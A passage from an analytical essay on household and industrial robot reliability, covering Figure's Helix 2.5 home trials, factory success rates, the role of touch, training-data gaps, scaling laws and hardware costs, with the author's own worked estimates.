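3. Did the robot have to complete the whole task? Partial credit can make a robot look far better. One model in *X2Real* finished under 5% of its tasks in familiar conditions but earned 34 points out of 100 for progress.

4. How fast was it compared with a person? Rivière and Denain put robots at typically three to ten times slower. Companies often speed up their videos, sometimes tenfold, so watching a demonstration is a poor way to find out.

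5. How often did people intervene? A robot can finish every task because someone keeps rescuing it. The person may be in another building and never appear on camera.

### Figure's test in thirty homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, reported a test that addresses most of these questions. Its robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data.

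*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, copies the counts from Figure's chart. The last two columns compare two models with the same design and the same training on the chores, but only one had been pretrained on Index, a dataset of people's everyday behaviour that Figure collects through a phone app.

| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
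|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 min per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 min per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet smooth | 1 min per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

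(Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.)

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the grading criteria before testing its robot, gave no partial credit, and counted a trial as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. Figure also set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiment and checked that none had appeared in its training data for the chores.

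Figure tested both models for the same study, so the jump from 8% to 56% shows how much pretraining helped, not how much robots improved over a year. Treating it as a growth rate would make household robots look nearly finished.

The homes and objects were unfamiliar, but Figure had already taught the robot each chore elsewhere, and the robot used a separately trained version of the model for each one. The test therefore suggests that a robot can do a learned chore in a home it hasn't seen before. It doesn't show whether a robot can do a chore it has never practised, and the household robot that Levine described would face such chores every week.

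Whole-task scoring makes the toy result look worse than it is. If the robot had the same chance of success with every toy, a 40% chance of clearing about 14 toys implies a 94% success rate per toy. On average it would leave about one toy on the floor, which many parents would accept. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel and 90% per pillow or duvet corner. So the robot probably handled individual objects best in the toy task, and scored lowest there simply because there were more of them. These are my estimates, and they assume that failures are independent, which they may not be, since a robot that can't reach under a low sofa will miss every toy there.

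Rivière and Denain think a general-purpose robot costing around $20,000 could find a large market if it did laundry and cleaning with better than 90% reliability. By the arithmetic above, Helix 2.5 would have to succeed with 99.25% of toys to clear all 14 in 90% of attempts. Its failure rate per toy would need to fall from about 6.3% to 0.75%, a factor of more than eight. Pretraining reduced it by a factor of about three.

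Speed is harder to judge because the published criteria only set maximum times, and people didn't do the same chores for comparison. The three-minute limit for a towel is very generous, but four minutes for a bed is closer to what a person might take, so the robot must have been reasonably quick in the bed trials that counted as successes.

With 420 attempts, chance alone would move the overall rate by about five percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger, since attempts in the same home share a floor plan and a bed. Figure was also testing its own product. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not been independently peer-reviewed. Figure itself cautions that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

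### Other evidence from homes and small businesses

Physical Intelligence has trained a single model, π0.7, to do many tasks. The company says π0.7 is as fast and robust as its earlier specialist models, each trained on one skill. The model also folded T-shirts 80% of the time on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. Experienced teleoperators did about as well when they first tried the task on that robot.

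The model's most publicised feat was putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company says barely appeared in its training data. It succeeded 5% of the time on its own and 95% when a person talked it through each step, according to Exame. The robot could evidently make the necessary movements but couldn't sequence them reliably on its own. Exame also reports that the model can't make toast from start to finish on a single command.

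It is disputed how new the air-fryer task was. Physical Intelligence found two episodes in its training data in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as some from a public dataset. In the public footage, The Decoder saw a robot arm open an air-fryer drawer and put a bottle inside, which is very close to doing it with a sweet potato. The company replies that recombining familiar pieces is what it means by generalising, and concedes that with so much data it can hardly tell which tasks are new. The reply is fair, since a plumber's skill also consists mostly of familiar pieces. But the overlap with the training data makes the company's results a weak guide to how the robot would do on a job that shares little with its training.

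In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other firms train its latest models on their own data and run them on their own robots. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck on a commercial site, and a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly after its makers spent four days improving the model. In each case, the partner records demonstrations, trains the model, watches it fail and uses the failures to decide what to record next.

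These examples cover many kinds of machines and materials, but each partner prepared its robot for its own job. They are also hard to score on how much people intervene. For example, the wheel loader has no operator inside, but someone may be watching it on a screen elsewhere.

RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) relays the company's claim that, in an earlier partnership, a robot folding laundry at a dry cleaner's ran autonomously 92% of the time. In an eight-hour shift, the other 8% comes to 38 minutes. That could mean one long breakdown or a hundred brief corrections. The difference matters a lot for cost, because a business can schedule one repair but needs somebody available all day to make a hundred corrections. Weave, which operates the robot, has remote specialists who intervene.

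Rivière and Denain provide the broadest independent assessment, though they reviewed published evidence rather than testing robots themselves. In February 2026 they rated 11 tasks that involve handling objects. Robots were in full commercial use for only one, picking and placing items in warehouses. Three others had worked reasonably well in laboratories: sorting packages, folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom. Robots had serious limits even in laboratories on five more, including cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish. They had barely begun to do the last two, cooking simple meals and assembling flat-pack furniture.

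Robots did much better at the three navigation tasks in the same review, all of which were in commercial use or on trial outside the laboratory. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be off by ten centimetres when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass.

Helix 2.5, which came out seven months after the review, provides stronger evidence that robots can tidy and make beds. But in a newer outside test, *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), none of five general-purpose robot models succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. The tasks required some common sense about objects, and the models weren't trained on them first. Models with quite different designs failed in similar ways, which suggests that the cause is something they share, perhaps their training data. The test included Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 but not π0.7 or Helix 2.5.

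### Robots in factories, warehouses and laundries

Success rates are much higher where a business can arrange the work around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks goods as different as books and bags of sweets, works at close to human speed in an area closed to people. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such warehouse systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan handles varied objects, but it always does the same thing with them in the same place.

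Commercial laundries are similar. The company DYNA says its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and that 99% met the quality standard. The remaining 1% is about 2,000 towels, which is tolerable because refolding a towel costs almost nothing. In an earlier test, a DYNA robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, which Rivière and Denain describe as about 60% of human speed. By my calculation, the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would need about a minute. That is a long time to fold a napkin, so either the folds were elaborate or the robot spent part of the day waiting.

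Figure's previous humanoid robot spent ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. Market Business News reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW prepared the factory for the robot by adding barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage.

Four results from 2026 come with success rates or error counts. It is safest to treat them all as companies' own figures.

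Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, reported that its nut-installing robot succeeded 90.2% of the time in March and 98% by July. The failure rate fell by nearly a factor of five in four months, the fastest improvement in this section. But this was a single task, where engineers can make rapid progress by fixing the most common faults in turn. Xiaomi's robots also completed an eight-hour sorting run, which shows endurance, but the company did not report how many times people intervened, so it is unclear how autonomously the robots worked.

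Leju, another Chinese company, claims a success rate above 98% for its Kuavo humanoid. Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model reportedly reached 96% at Mercedes.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. A score of 96% could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts or from 960 in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 80% to 99.9% in the first case and about 95% to 97% in the second.

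### What 98% means over a shift

At a 98% success rate, an employer using Kuavo would see about 15 failures in an eight-hour shift, or one every half hour. Each cycle takes 37.5 seconds, so the robot gets through 768 in a shift.

Whether 15 failures are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, the fixes take 77 minutes per shift, and one attendant could look after about six robots at most. If the robot notices the failure and tries again, a person has to step in much less often. If the attempts were independent, two failures in a row would happen once in 2,500 cycles, or about once every three shifts. In practice, a bent part or a bad camera angle will often make the second attempt fail too. The worst case is a failure nobody notices, since a loose nut can travel a long way before it causes trouble.

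The robot could make up for its slow pace by working longer hours. A worker who takes 15 seconds per cycle completes 1,920 cycles in eight hours, and the robot needs 20 hours to do as many. Rivière and Denain use 20 hours as a plausible working day for a robot, so one Kuavo could roughly match one worker's daily output, with 38 failures. Full automation also requires that it do so at no greater cost, which depends on the price of the robot and the pay of the person who deals with the failures.

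The table applies the same 768 cycles to other success rates, including those of robots that work at a different pace. The last column shows how often a robot would complete fifty steps in a row if one failure spoiled the whole job.

| Success rate per step | Failures in 768 cycles | Chance of fifty successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (Xiaomi, March) | 75 | 0.6% |
| 96% (Gemini Robotics 2.5) | 31 | 13% |
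| 98% (Xiaomi, July; Kuavo at least) | 15 | 36% |
| 99% | 8 | 61% |
| 99.87% (lower limit for PIABOT's G2) | 1 | 94% |
| 99.99% | 0.08 | 99.5% |

Small failure rates add up over a long job, as in Ord's half-life model of digital tasks. To complete fifty steps 98% of the time, a robot could fail only once in about 2,500 steps, unless it can repair its own mistakes. Figure describes Helix 2.5 already repairing some of its mistakes, by backing up to reposition itself and walking round a bed to fix a bad fold.

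PIABOT's run of 2,283 tasks without an error, listed in the table, shows with 95% confidence that its robot's failure rate is below about 0.13%. A robot with that failure rate would still have a 5% chance of completing a run that long without an error. At Kuavo's pace, a rate below 0.13% would mean at most about one failure per shift. The calculation assumes that the tasks were independent, that conditions stayed the same, and that PIABOT didn't pick its best run out of several, since a long error-free run becomes more likely as more runs are recorded.

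Even if the limit is correct, it applies only to that task, not to a different part, a different factory or a cupboard full of bottles.

### Reliability at one task and ability at many

The factory robots are reliable enough to meet the standard for dexterity, but they don't handle enough variety. Figure's robot came much closer on variety in its home test but failed 44% of the time. None of these robots combines reliability with variety, so their best results together overstate what any one of them can do.

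An optimist could answer that robots don't need generality, because engineers might train them on one task after another until they had covered all manual work. If there were 10,000 manual tasks and each took a team four days, as the edge-smoothing job did, 160 teams working 250 days a year could cover them all in one year, which is a small effort by the standards of the AI industry.

The calculation fails because "repair a leaking joint" would be one entry on the list but is many different tasks in practice. A factory can spend four days training a robot because the part will be the same tomorrow, while a plumber's robot would have to make the repair in each house on the first visit. Rivière and Denain therefore treat transfer to new objects, places and tasks as the main bottleneck, ahead of speed.

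Factories may also benefit least from better robot hands. Rivière and Denain report one view that manufacturers long ago divided their work into specialised tasks for simple machines and thinking tasks for people, leaving few jobs that only a more dexterous robot could automate. They also report the opposing view that cheaper, more adaptable robots could be used in small workshops that can't justify a custom assembly line.

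The task in the review most like the plumber's job is connecting cables inside a desktop computer, where the robot has little room and can barely see what it is doing. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted it. Robots have done well when the sockets are out in the open. In one experiment, a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without failure, taking 27 seconds each, and the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs.

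## Why dexterity is hard to learn, and how fast that could change

A robot that fails to plug in a cable inside a computer may be unable to feel the socket, may have had too little practice, or may have bad fingers. These problems would take different amounts of time to fix. A company with enough money can buy more practice within months, while sturdier fingers will probably take years of ordinary engineering. If the robot can't feel the socket, the solution may still require basic research, and recording more video won't help much.

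### Brooks's argument about touch

Optimists expect robots to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In those fields, researchers stopped writing detailed rules and let a neural network learn the whole task from examples, an approach called end-to-end learning. They think training a network on enough recordings of human hands at work will produce a dexterous robot.

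Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers prepared the input using knowledge of how people hear, see and write. Before a speech system learns from a recording, software usually boosts the high frequencies that carry consonants, cuts the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this processing comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. Image-labelling networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text that another program has split into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

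People have no comparable history of recording touch. They can record a song, send it abroad and play it back years later, but nobody can do that with the feeling of a thread catching. Engineers therefore don't know which parts of the touch signal a robot needs, and most of them aren't recording any of it.

A record of touch would have to capture many signals. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a loose match from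 the table, and takes four times as long.

In September 2025, Brooks noted that Figure and Tesla were both relying on video of people doing chores. Teleoperation adds little force data. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, points out that operators usually feel no force at the wrist, get no sense of touch and can do little with a robot's fingers except open and close them. He guesses that this limits precision to one to three centimetres. That is good enough for a towel, because the operator can see the corner and the cloth hardly pushes back, but far too coarse for starting a nut on a thread.

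Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Most current methods train a policy, which maps what the robot senses now to what it does next. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* gives the example of finding one shirt in a stuffed gym bag, which people can do by feel without emptying the bag.

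### How far robots get without it

The match experiment also gives the optimists some support, because the woman did light the second match, in about 28 seconds. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm.

Robots that rely on cameras have also done more than Brooks's argument suggests. When Patel visited Physical Intelligence, he turned a pair of shorts inside out to confuse a robot that was folding laundry. The robot turned them right side out and folded them, using two-fingered grippers and a model whose input covered only about the previous second.

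Companies have also found a cheap way to capture some of the effects of touch. Generalist, which trains robot control models, records people's movements with wearable devices as they work. According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, remotely operated robots move more slowly and less fluidly, partly because their operators can't feel forces. People wearing the devices can feel them, so the recordings include the small corrections they make in response. A robot can copy these corrections, but it may not detect when they're needed if it can't sense what the person felt.

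Other engineers measure force directly. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that Flexiv combines vision and force sensing to push memory cards into running servers, and that a Shanghai factory already uses the system. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove. The wearer controls the robot's fingers and feels the forces at their joints, so the recordings pair movements with touch. Brooks considers this progress, but still far from human touch.

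Flexiv's robot works with far fewer than 17,000 receptors, which suggests that crude force sensing may be enough for jobs where the parts never change. To find out how much varied work depends on touch, researchers could train two robots that differ only in whether they have touch sensors, then test them on tasks where their own fingers hide the object from view. If only the robot without touch stops improving as its training data grows, Brooks is right. My guess is that touch will be necessary for the nut behind the waste pipe but not for most laundry.

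### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of how little practice robots have had is by Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, he calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the words and images used to train large AI models.

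Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. The biggest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026).

Robots need video paired with the commands that moved the robot, and the internet has hardly any of that. Goldberg put the largest such dataset at about one year of video. Physical Intelligence's first collection was about the same size, roughly 10,000 hours according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* (a year has 8,760). The largest dataset took just under a year to gather, and at that rate robots would need 100,000 years to catch up with language models.

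Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long. He accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says that robot surgeons and butlers won't arrive within two years, five years "or even 10 years". He also thinks robots may need more data than language models did, because moving is more complicated than writing.

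The size of the data gap depends heavily on how data is measured. Scientific American quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. LeCun is counting the raw visual information that reaches the eyes. In Goldberg's units, four years of experience is 25,000 times less than a language model gets, so the two ways of counting differ by a factor of more than a million. Levine's estimate falls between them. He told Patel that Physical Intelligence's data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text together, and that nobody knows how much data robots need.

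### Could a fleet of robots close the gap?

Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by City News Service. If each robot recorded 2,000 hours of work a year, about as many as a full-time employee works, together they would collect 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years of experience, annually. Collecting 100,000 years of experience would take about 17 years if the fleet stayed the same size, or a little over four if it doubled every year.

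The industry expects humanoid shipments to roughly double each year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030, growing at nearly 95% a year.

The 17-year estimate is optimistic for several reasons. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives a lower count of 19,100 robots for the same six months, which would lengthen the estimate to 23 years. Unitree, the second-largest maker, sells mostly its G1 model, which is strongest in research and education, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Many of those robots won't handle objects for 2,000 hours a year. Goldberg adds that industry saves little of the data its working robots produce.

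Repetition is a bigger problem. A robot that has spent a thousand hours putting the same part in the same tray learns very little from the next thousand. Over four years, Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data, more than 20 times the largest dataset in Goldberg's comparison. The machines sorted more than 100 million packages in that time, so the data comes to about seven seconds per package. It made them better at sorting packages and helped Ambi build machines that stack packages, but nobody would expect it to teach a robot to cook. Levine points out that even within one varied task, each moment of video looks almost the same as the moment before.

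The table shows how long the fleet would take if it learned something new in only some of its hours. I calculated these times assuming that the doubling fleet grows at the start of each year.

| Share of hours that count | Years of useful experience in the first year | Time to 100,000 years, constant fleet | Time to 100,000 years, fleet doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,700 | 17 years | 4.2 years |
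| One in 10 | 570 | 175 years | 7.4 years |
| One in 100 | 57 | 1,750 years | 10.7 years |

If the fleet keeps doubling, discarding 99% of the hours adds only six and a half years. But the fleet would have to reach about 25 million robots by the end, and customers won't buy that many unless the robots are already useful.

### Recording people instead

The data gap has shrunk mostly because companies record people. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, three months after Goldberg's editorial. By April 2026 the company had more than half a million hours, or 57 years. It trained GEN-1's base model entirely on data from people wearing its devices, then added about an hour of robot data for each task.

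If those hours count in full, the gap has fallen from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold, and closing it would take nearly eleven more doublings. Potter cites Epoch AI's finding that language datasets have doubled about every six months. Robot datasets growing that fast from April 2026 would reach 100,000 years in the autumn of 2031, or in early 2037 if they doubled once a year. The discounted dates for AI to complete year-long digital projects overlap with this range, running from mid-2030 to mid-2034, so the data gap alone doesn't show which skill will come last. Both dataset dates also assume continued doubling. Generalist was adding about 10,000 hours a week in November, and at that constant rate the remaining gap would take nearly 1,700 years to close.

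An hour of video of human work may be worth less for training a robot than an hour of robot demonstrations. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) tested this on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. With no extra training, the model succeeded 63.8% of the time. Adding 10,000 hours of first-person human video raised that to 75.3%, while adding 2,000 hours of robot demonstrations instead raised it to 74.7%. Based on all its results, the paper estimates that four to five hours of video are worth one hour of demonstrations. The video is noisy because the camera moves with the person's head, and it doesn't record what a robot's motors should do.

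*HumanEgo* (2026) reports the opposite. In a bread-serving task, a model trained on 30 minutes of human video succeeded 95% of the time, while the same type of model trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded 65% of the time. The two results are compatible, because people in the bread experiment recorded exactly the task the robot had to do, whereas broad video contains whatever people happened to be doing. They also moved more smoothly than a teleoperator and wasted less time, so each half hour contained more useful practice. A company could therefore use broad video for general training and a few minutes of purpose-made video for each new job.

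Ordinary internet video is harder to use. By Goldberg's count, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but working out exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is still an unsolved problem. Levine is more hopeful, because he thinks a robot that can already act could pick out the relevant parts of a video. He compares a robot trained only on video to someone who watches sport for a year and only then learns that he has to play tennis.

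A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one. Simulation works well for teaching robots to run and do backflips, but badly for teaching them to use their hands, because contact depends on tiny bends and patches of friction that nobody can model accurately. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Levine doesn't expect more computing power to fix this, since a simulator contains only what its makers already know about the world. He expects simulation to become useful for rehearsal once robots have learned enough from the real world.

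### What scaling laws can predict

A scaling law is a formula relating a model's performance to its size or amount of training data. Such laws gave AI companies the confidence to spend billions on language models, and robotics companies would like scaling laws of their own.

| Source | What increases | What the researchers measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, GEN-0 | Pretraining data, up to 270,000 hours | Error in predicting the next movement, on 16 sets of tasks | Power law |
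| *EgoScale* | Human video, 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Error in predicting people's movements in new videos | Same improvement with each doubling |
| *Zeva-Ego* | Human video, up to 10,000 hours, or robot data, up to 2,000 hours | Success rate in simulation | Steady rise |
| *The Curse of Precision* | Number of demonstrations | Failure rate on three tasks | Power law |

Generalist's law has the form

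L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the prediction error, D is the amount of pretraining data, D_c is a constant and α determines how fast the error falls. The value of α matters enormously. If it is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error. If it is 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much. Generalist also found that its smallest model, with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving.

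The line in *EgoScale* (2026) fits the data very closely, with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would be perfect. But it is based on only five dataset sizes, and it has to flatten eventually because error can't fall below zero.

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, because a robot could predict almost every movement correctly and still drop a glass by getting one wrong. In both projects, though, models with more pretraining also did better on real robots. Generalist's evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. These results are encouraging, but they cover tasks the developers chose, and they can't be used to calculate how often a robot would succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen.

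Generalist's own progress shows how limited the scaling law is. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, average success on a few tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, rose from 64% to 99%. The failure rate fell 36-fold while the dataset roughly doubled. Better training methods, more computing power and practice on the robots must explain much of that improvement. Robots may therefore improve faster than the data alone suggests, but nobody can use the scaling law to predict when those improvements will come.

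*The Curse of Precision* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It covers inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball, and relates the number of demonstrations N to the error P that the task allows:

log N = a + b / (P − c)

Here a, b and c are constants for a given task and success rate. As P approaches the limit c, the number of demonstrations rises steeply. In a hypothetical case where c is zero and a tolerance of 4 millimetres takes 10 times as many demonstrations as a very loose tolerance, 2 millimetres would take 100 times as many as the loose one, and 1 millimetre would take 10,000 times as many.

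If the law holds for ordinary manual work, a robot's success with laundry is very weak evidence that it will soon manage plumbing. Tasks that allow Holson's one to three centimetres would take relatively little data to learn, while fitting a screw thread would take a great deal. Touch could reduce the precision needed. A person wiggles a nut on a bolt until it catches, and a robot that could feel contact might also manage with looser aim. The shortage of data may therefore be partly a result of the lack of touch.

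### Levine's case for learning on the job

Levine thinks the better question is how much data robots need before they can start doing useful work. After that, he expects the work to supply the data, in what he calls a flywheel. Customers would pay for useful robots, the robots would record what happened, and the recordings would help make the next version useful for more tasks.

Patel objected that millions of people already use language models, yet this use hasn't taught the models to do every office job. Levine answered that physical mistakes are easier to learn from. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out, but anyone can see that a T-shirt is badly folded, and the robot can try again. Many physical mistakes also do little harm. Parents will let a child wash dishes unsupervised and risk a broken plate, but they wouldn't let the child learn to drive alone. Levine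 used this difference to explain why household robots might spread faster than driverless cars did.

He also expects language models to supply common sense, so that robots needn't make every mistake themselves. A model trained on text about wet floors can infer what a "slippery" sign means before the robot falls. People nearby can help too. Once Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model was good enough, the company's researchers could improve it further by telling it in words which object to pick up next. Robots also sometimes combine old skills in ways nobody set out to teach them. One of the company's robots picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the spare back into the bin.

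The laundries and factories described earlier arguably count as the useful work that Levine was waiting for. Evidence since his interview also supports what he said about improvement within a single job. Xiaomi cut its nut-installing robot's failures nearly fivefold in four months. At a headlight factory, JAKA's engineers reduced a robot's time per box from 105 seconds to 28 within a month, according to City News Service. AgiBot took about four months to get its first factory workstation running but only one to two weeks for each copy, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports.

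These examples support Levine's flywheel less than they seem to. JAKA credits its own team with the faster cycle, and AgiBot's copies do the same job as the original. The flywheel requires experience at one job to make the next job easier, as Ambi's sorting did for stacking, and there is little public evidence of that across tasks that differ more. The largest robot-learning datasets still come from people. In Shanghai, a company called ManiFormer runs an app through which workers take on assignments to record their movements on factory floors. There would be little reason to pay for these recordings if working robots already produced enough varied data.

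Transfer between tasks has improved without the flywheel. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, from August 2026. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, and when they replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand, then tipped them into the bowl. The model can also attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knew how to do, so it probably can't teach a grip that is missing from the model's training.

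Levine's argument is also weakest in the skilled trades. A bad pipe joint may hold for three weeks before it leaks, and by then the robot has made a hundred others. Levine acknowledges that some physical tasks are critical for safety. Goldberg shares his hope for a flywheel but wants engineers to start it with conventional, testable software for geometry and motion planning, so that robots are reliable enough to sell before they have learned everything from data. The case for the flywheel would be much stronger if a company showed that teaching its robots a tenth kind of job took far less new human data than teaching them a second.

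### Hands, batteries and price

Even a perfectly trained robot might wear out its fingers. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. Suction cups are the other common choice, and delivery companies have changed their packaging to suit them.

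Much work may not need more dexterous hands. Ken Goldberg argues in *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, an episode of The Investor's Podcast, that simple grippers often outperform hands modelled on human ones. A gripper has fewer parts that can break and fewer movements for the robot to learn. But full automation also includes tasks such as turning a key while holding a door, feeding a wire through a gap, and using tools made for human hands.

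Durability matters because robots have to work long hours to compensate for being slow. At the pace of Leju's Kuavo, a robot working 20 hours a day would make about 700,000 grips a year. Companies advertise long runs without mistakes, such as the 1,800 blocks that a GEN-1 robot packed in a row, but a hand would need to complete nearly 400 such runs to last a year. Figures on how many hours a jointed hand lasts in daily use would be far more informative.

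Batteries are a smaller obstacle. Fixed arms can plug into the wall, and UBTECH's Walker S2 humanoid swaps its own battery. If a battery lasted two hours and the swap took three minutes, the robot would lose about 2% of its working time. A robot on a building site or in a customer's home would have to bring spares or recharge, which is inconvenient but gives employers little reason to keep using people.

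Humanoids are also cheaper than many people assume. IDC valued the market in the first half of 2026 at $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot. Shipments rose 432% from a year earlier and revenue rose 322%, so the average price fell by about a fifth. Some of that drop may reflect a shift towards smaller models. Smart Analytics Global, the firm behind TechRepublic's lower count, expects about 60,000 robots and $1.6 billion in revenue for the whole year, or about $27,000 per robot. These averages include small research robots, so an industrial humanoid may cost considerably more.

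A $30,000 robot that runs 2,000 hours a year for three years costs $5 an hour. If it takes two and a half times as long as a person, as Kuavo does, it would cost $12.50 for each hour of human work it replaced. Running it 20 hours a day would cut that to about $3.40, if it lasted 22,000 hours. Repairs could easily cancel the saving. If a $2,000 hand wore out every 500 hours, it would add $4 to each hour the robot ran, or $10 to each hour of human work replaced. These figures leave out electricity and the wages of whoever deals with the failures.

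Teleoperation is a rough test of whether the hardware is good enough. If a skilled person can repair the joint under the sink by controlling a robot's arms, the hands are adequate and the robot only lacks the skill to use them. If the person fails, the fault could be in the fingers or in the missing sense of touch. A device like the MIT glove, which lets the operator feel some of the force, could help show which.

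## How each constraint depends on the other

When a person repairs a sink by controlling a robot's arms, the person provides the dexterity and also decides which part to replace and when to stop. A robot working alone would need both abilities. Progress in one can also affect the other, since AI agents that can run long projects might do the research that makes robots dexterous.

### Why good hands aren't enough

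Levine told Patel that his company has its robots fold T-shirts to show that the basic methods work. His goal is a household robot that works for six months or a year from a single instruction about meals and laundry. It should also ask every Monday what to buy, and if the owner wants an unfamiliar salad one evening, it should look up the recipe and go out for the ingredients. Besides dexterity, Levine's list of what this takes includes common sense, safety, continuous learning and the ability to fix mistakes.

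The instruction covers a year, but it is probably less demanding than that suggests. Tuesday's dinner hardly depends on Saturday's laundry, so METR wouldn't count the year as one long task. A robot that ruined one dinner in 100 would ruin about two in six months, and the rest would be fine. A few things stretch over months, such as remembering that a guest can't eat nuts or noticing that the owner has stopped finishing meals. I guess a household robot needs a horizon of a few days and a very good memory, which is much less than replacing a hospital's appointment system requires.

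A robot can have the dexterity for a task but lack the judgment to do it alone. Physical Intelligence's robot rarely got a sweet potato into an air fryer unless a person talked it through the steps. Patel made a similar point about baristas, who also restock shelves, fix the machine and go back and forth to the till, so a robot that can only pour coffee would leave most of the work to someone else.

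Robots can get some of the agency they lack from digital systems. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes robots in which a general-purpose agent plans the job and calls a vision-language-action model to carry out the movements, much as a programming agent calls a search tool. If digital agents learn to run long projects, robots could use much of that ability. Better grippers, however, would not help with the hospital's software project, so slow progress in dexterity would hold back only physical work. Slow progress in agency would hold back office work as well.

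### Could AI agents do the robotics research?

There is a simple argument that dexterity will follow soon after agency. Robotics research is a long project, and much of it is writing code. If AI could do all of it, a company could run thousands of copies of its best engineer. Several experiments in 2026 tested small parts of this idea.

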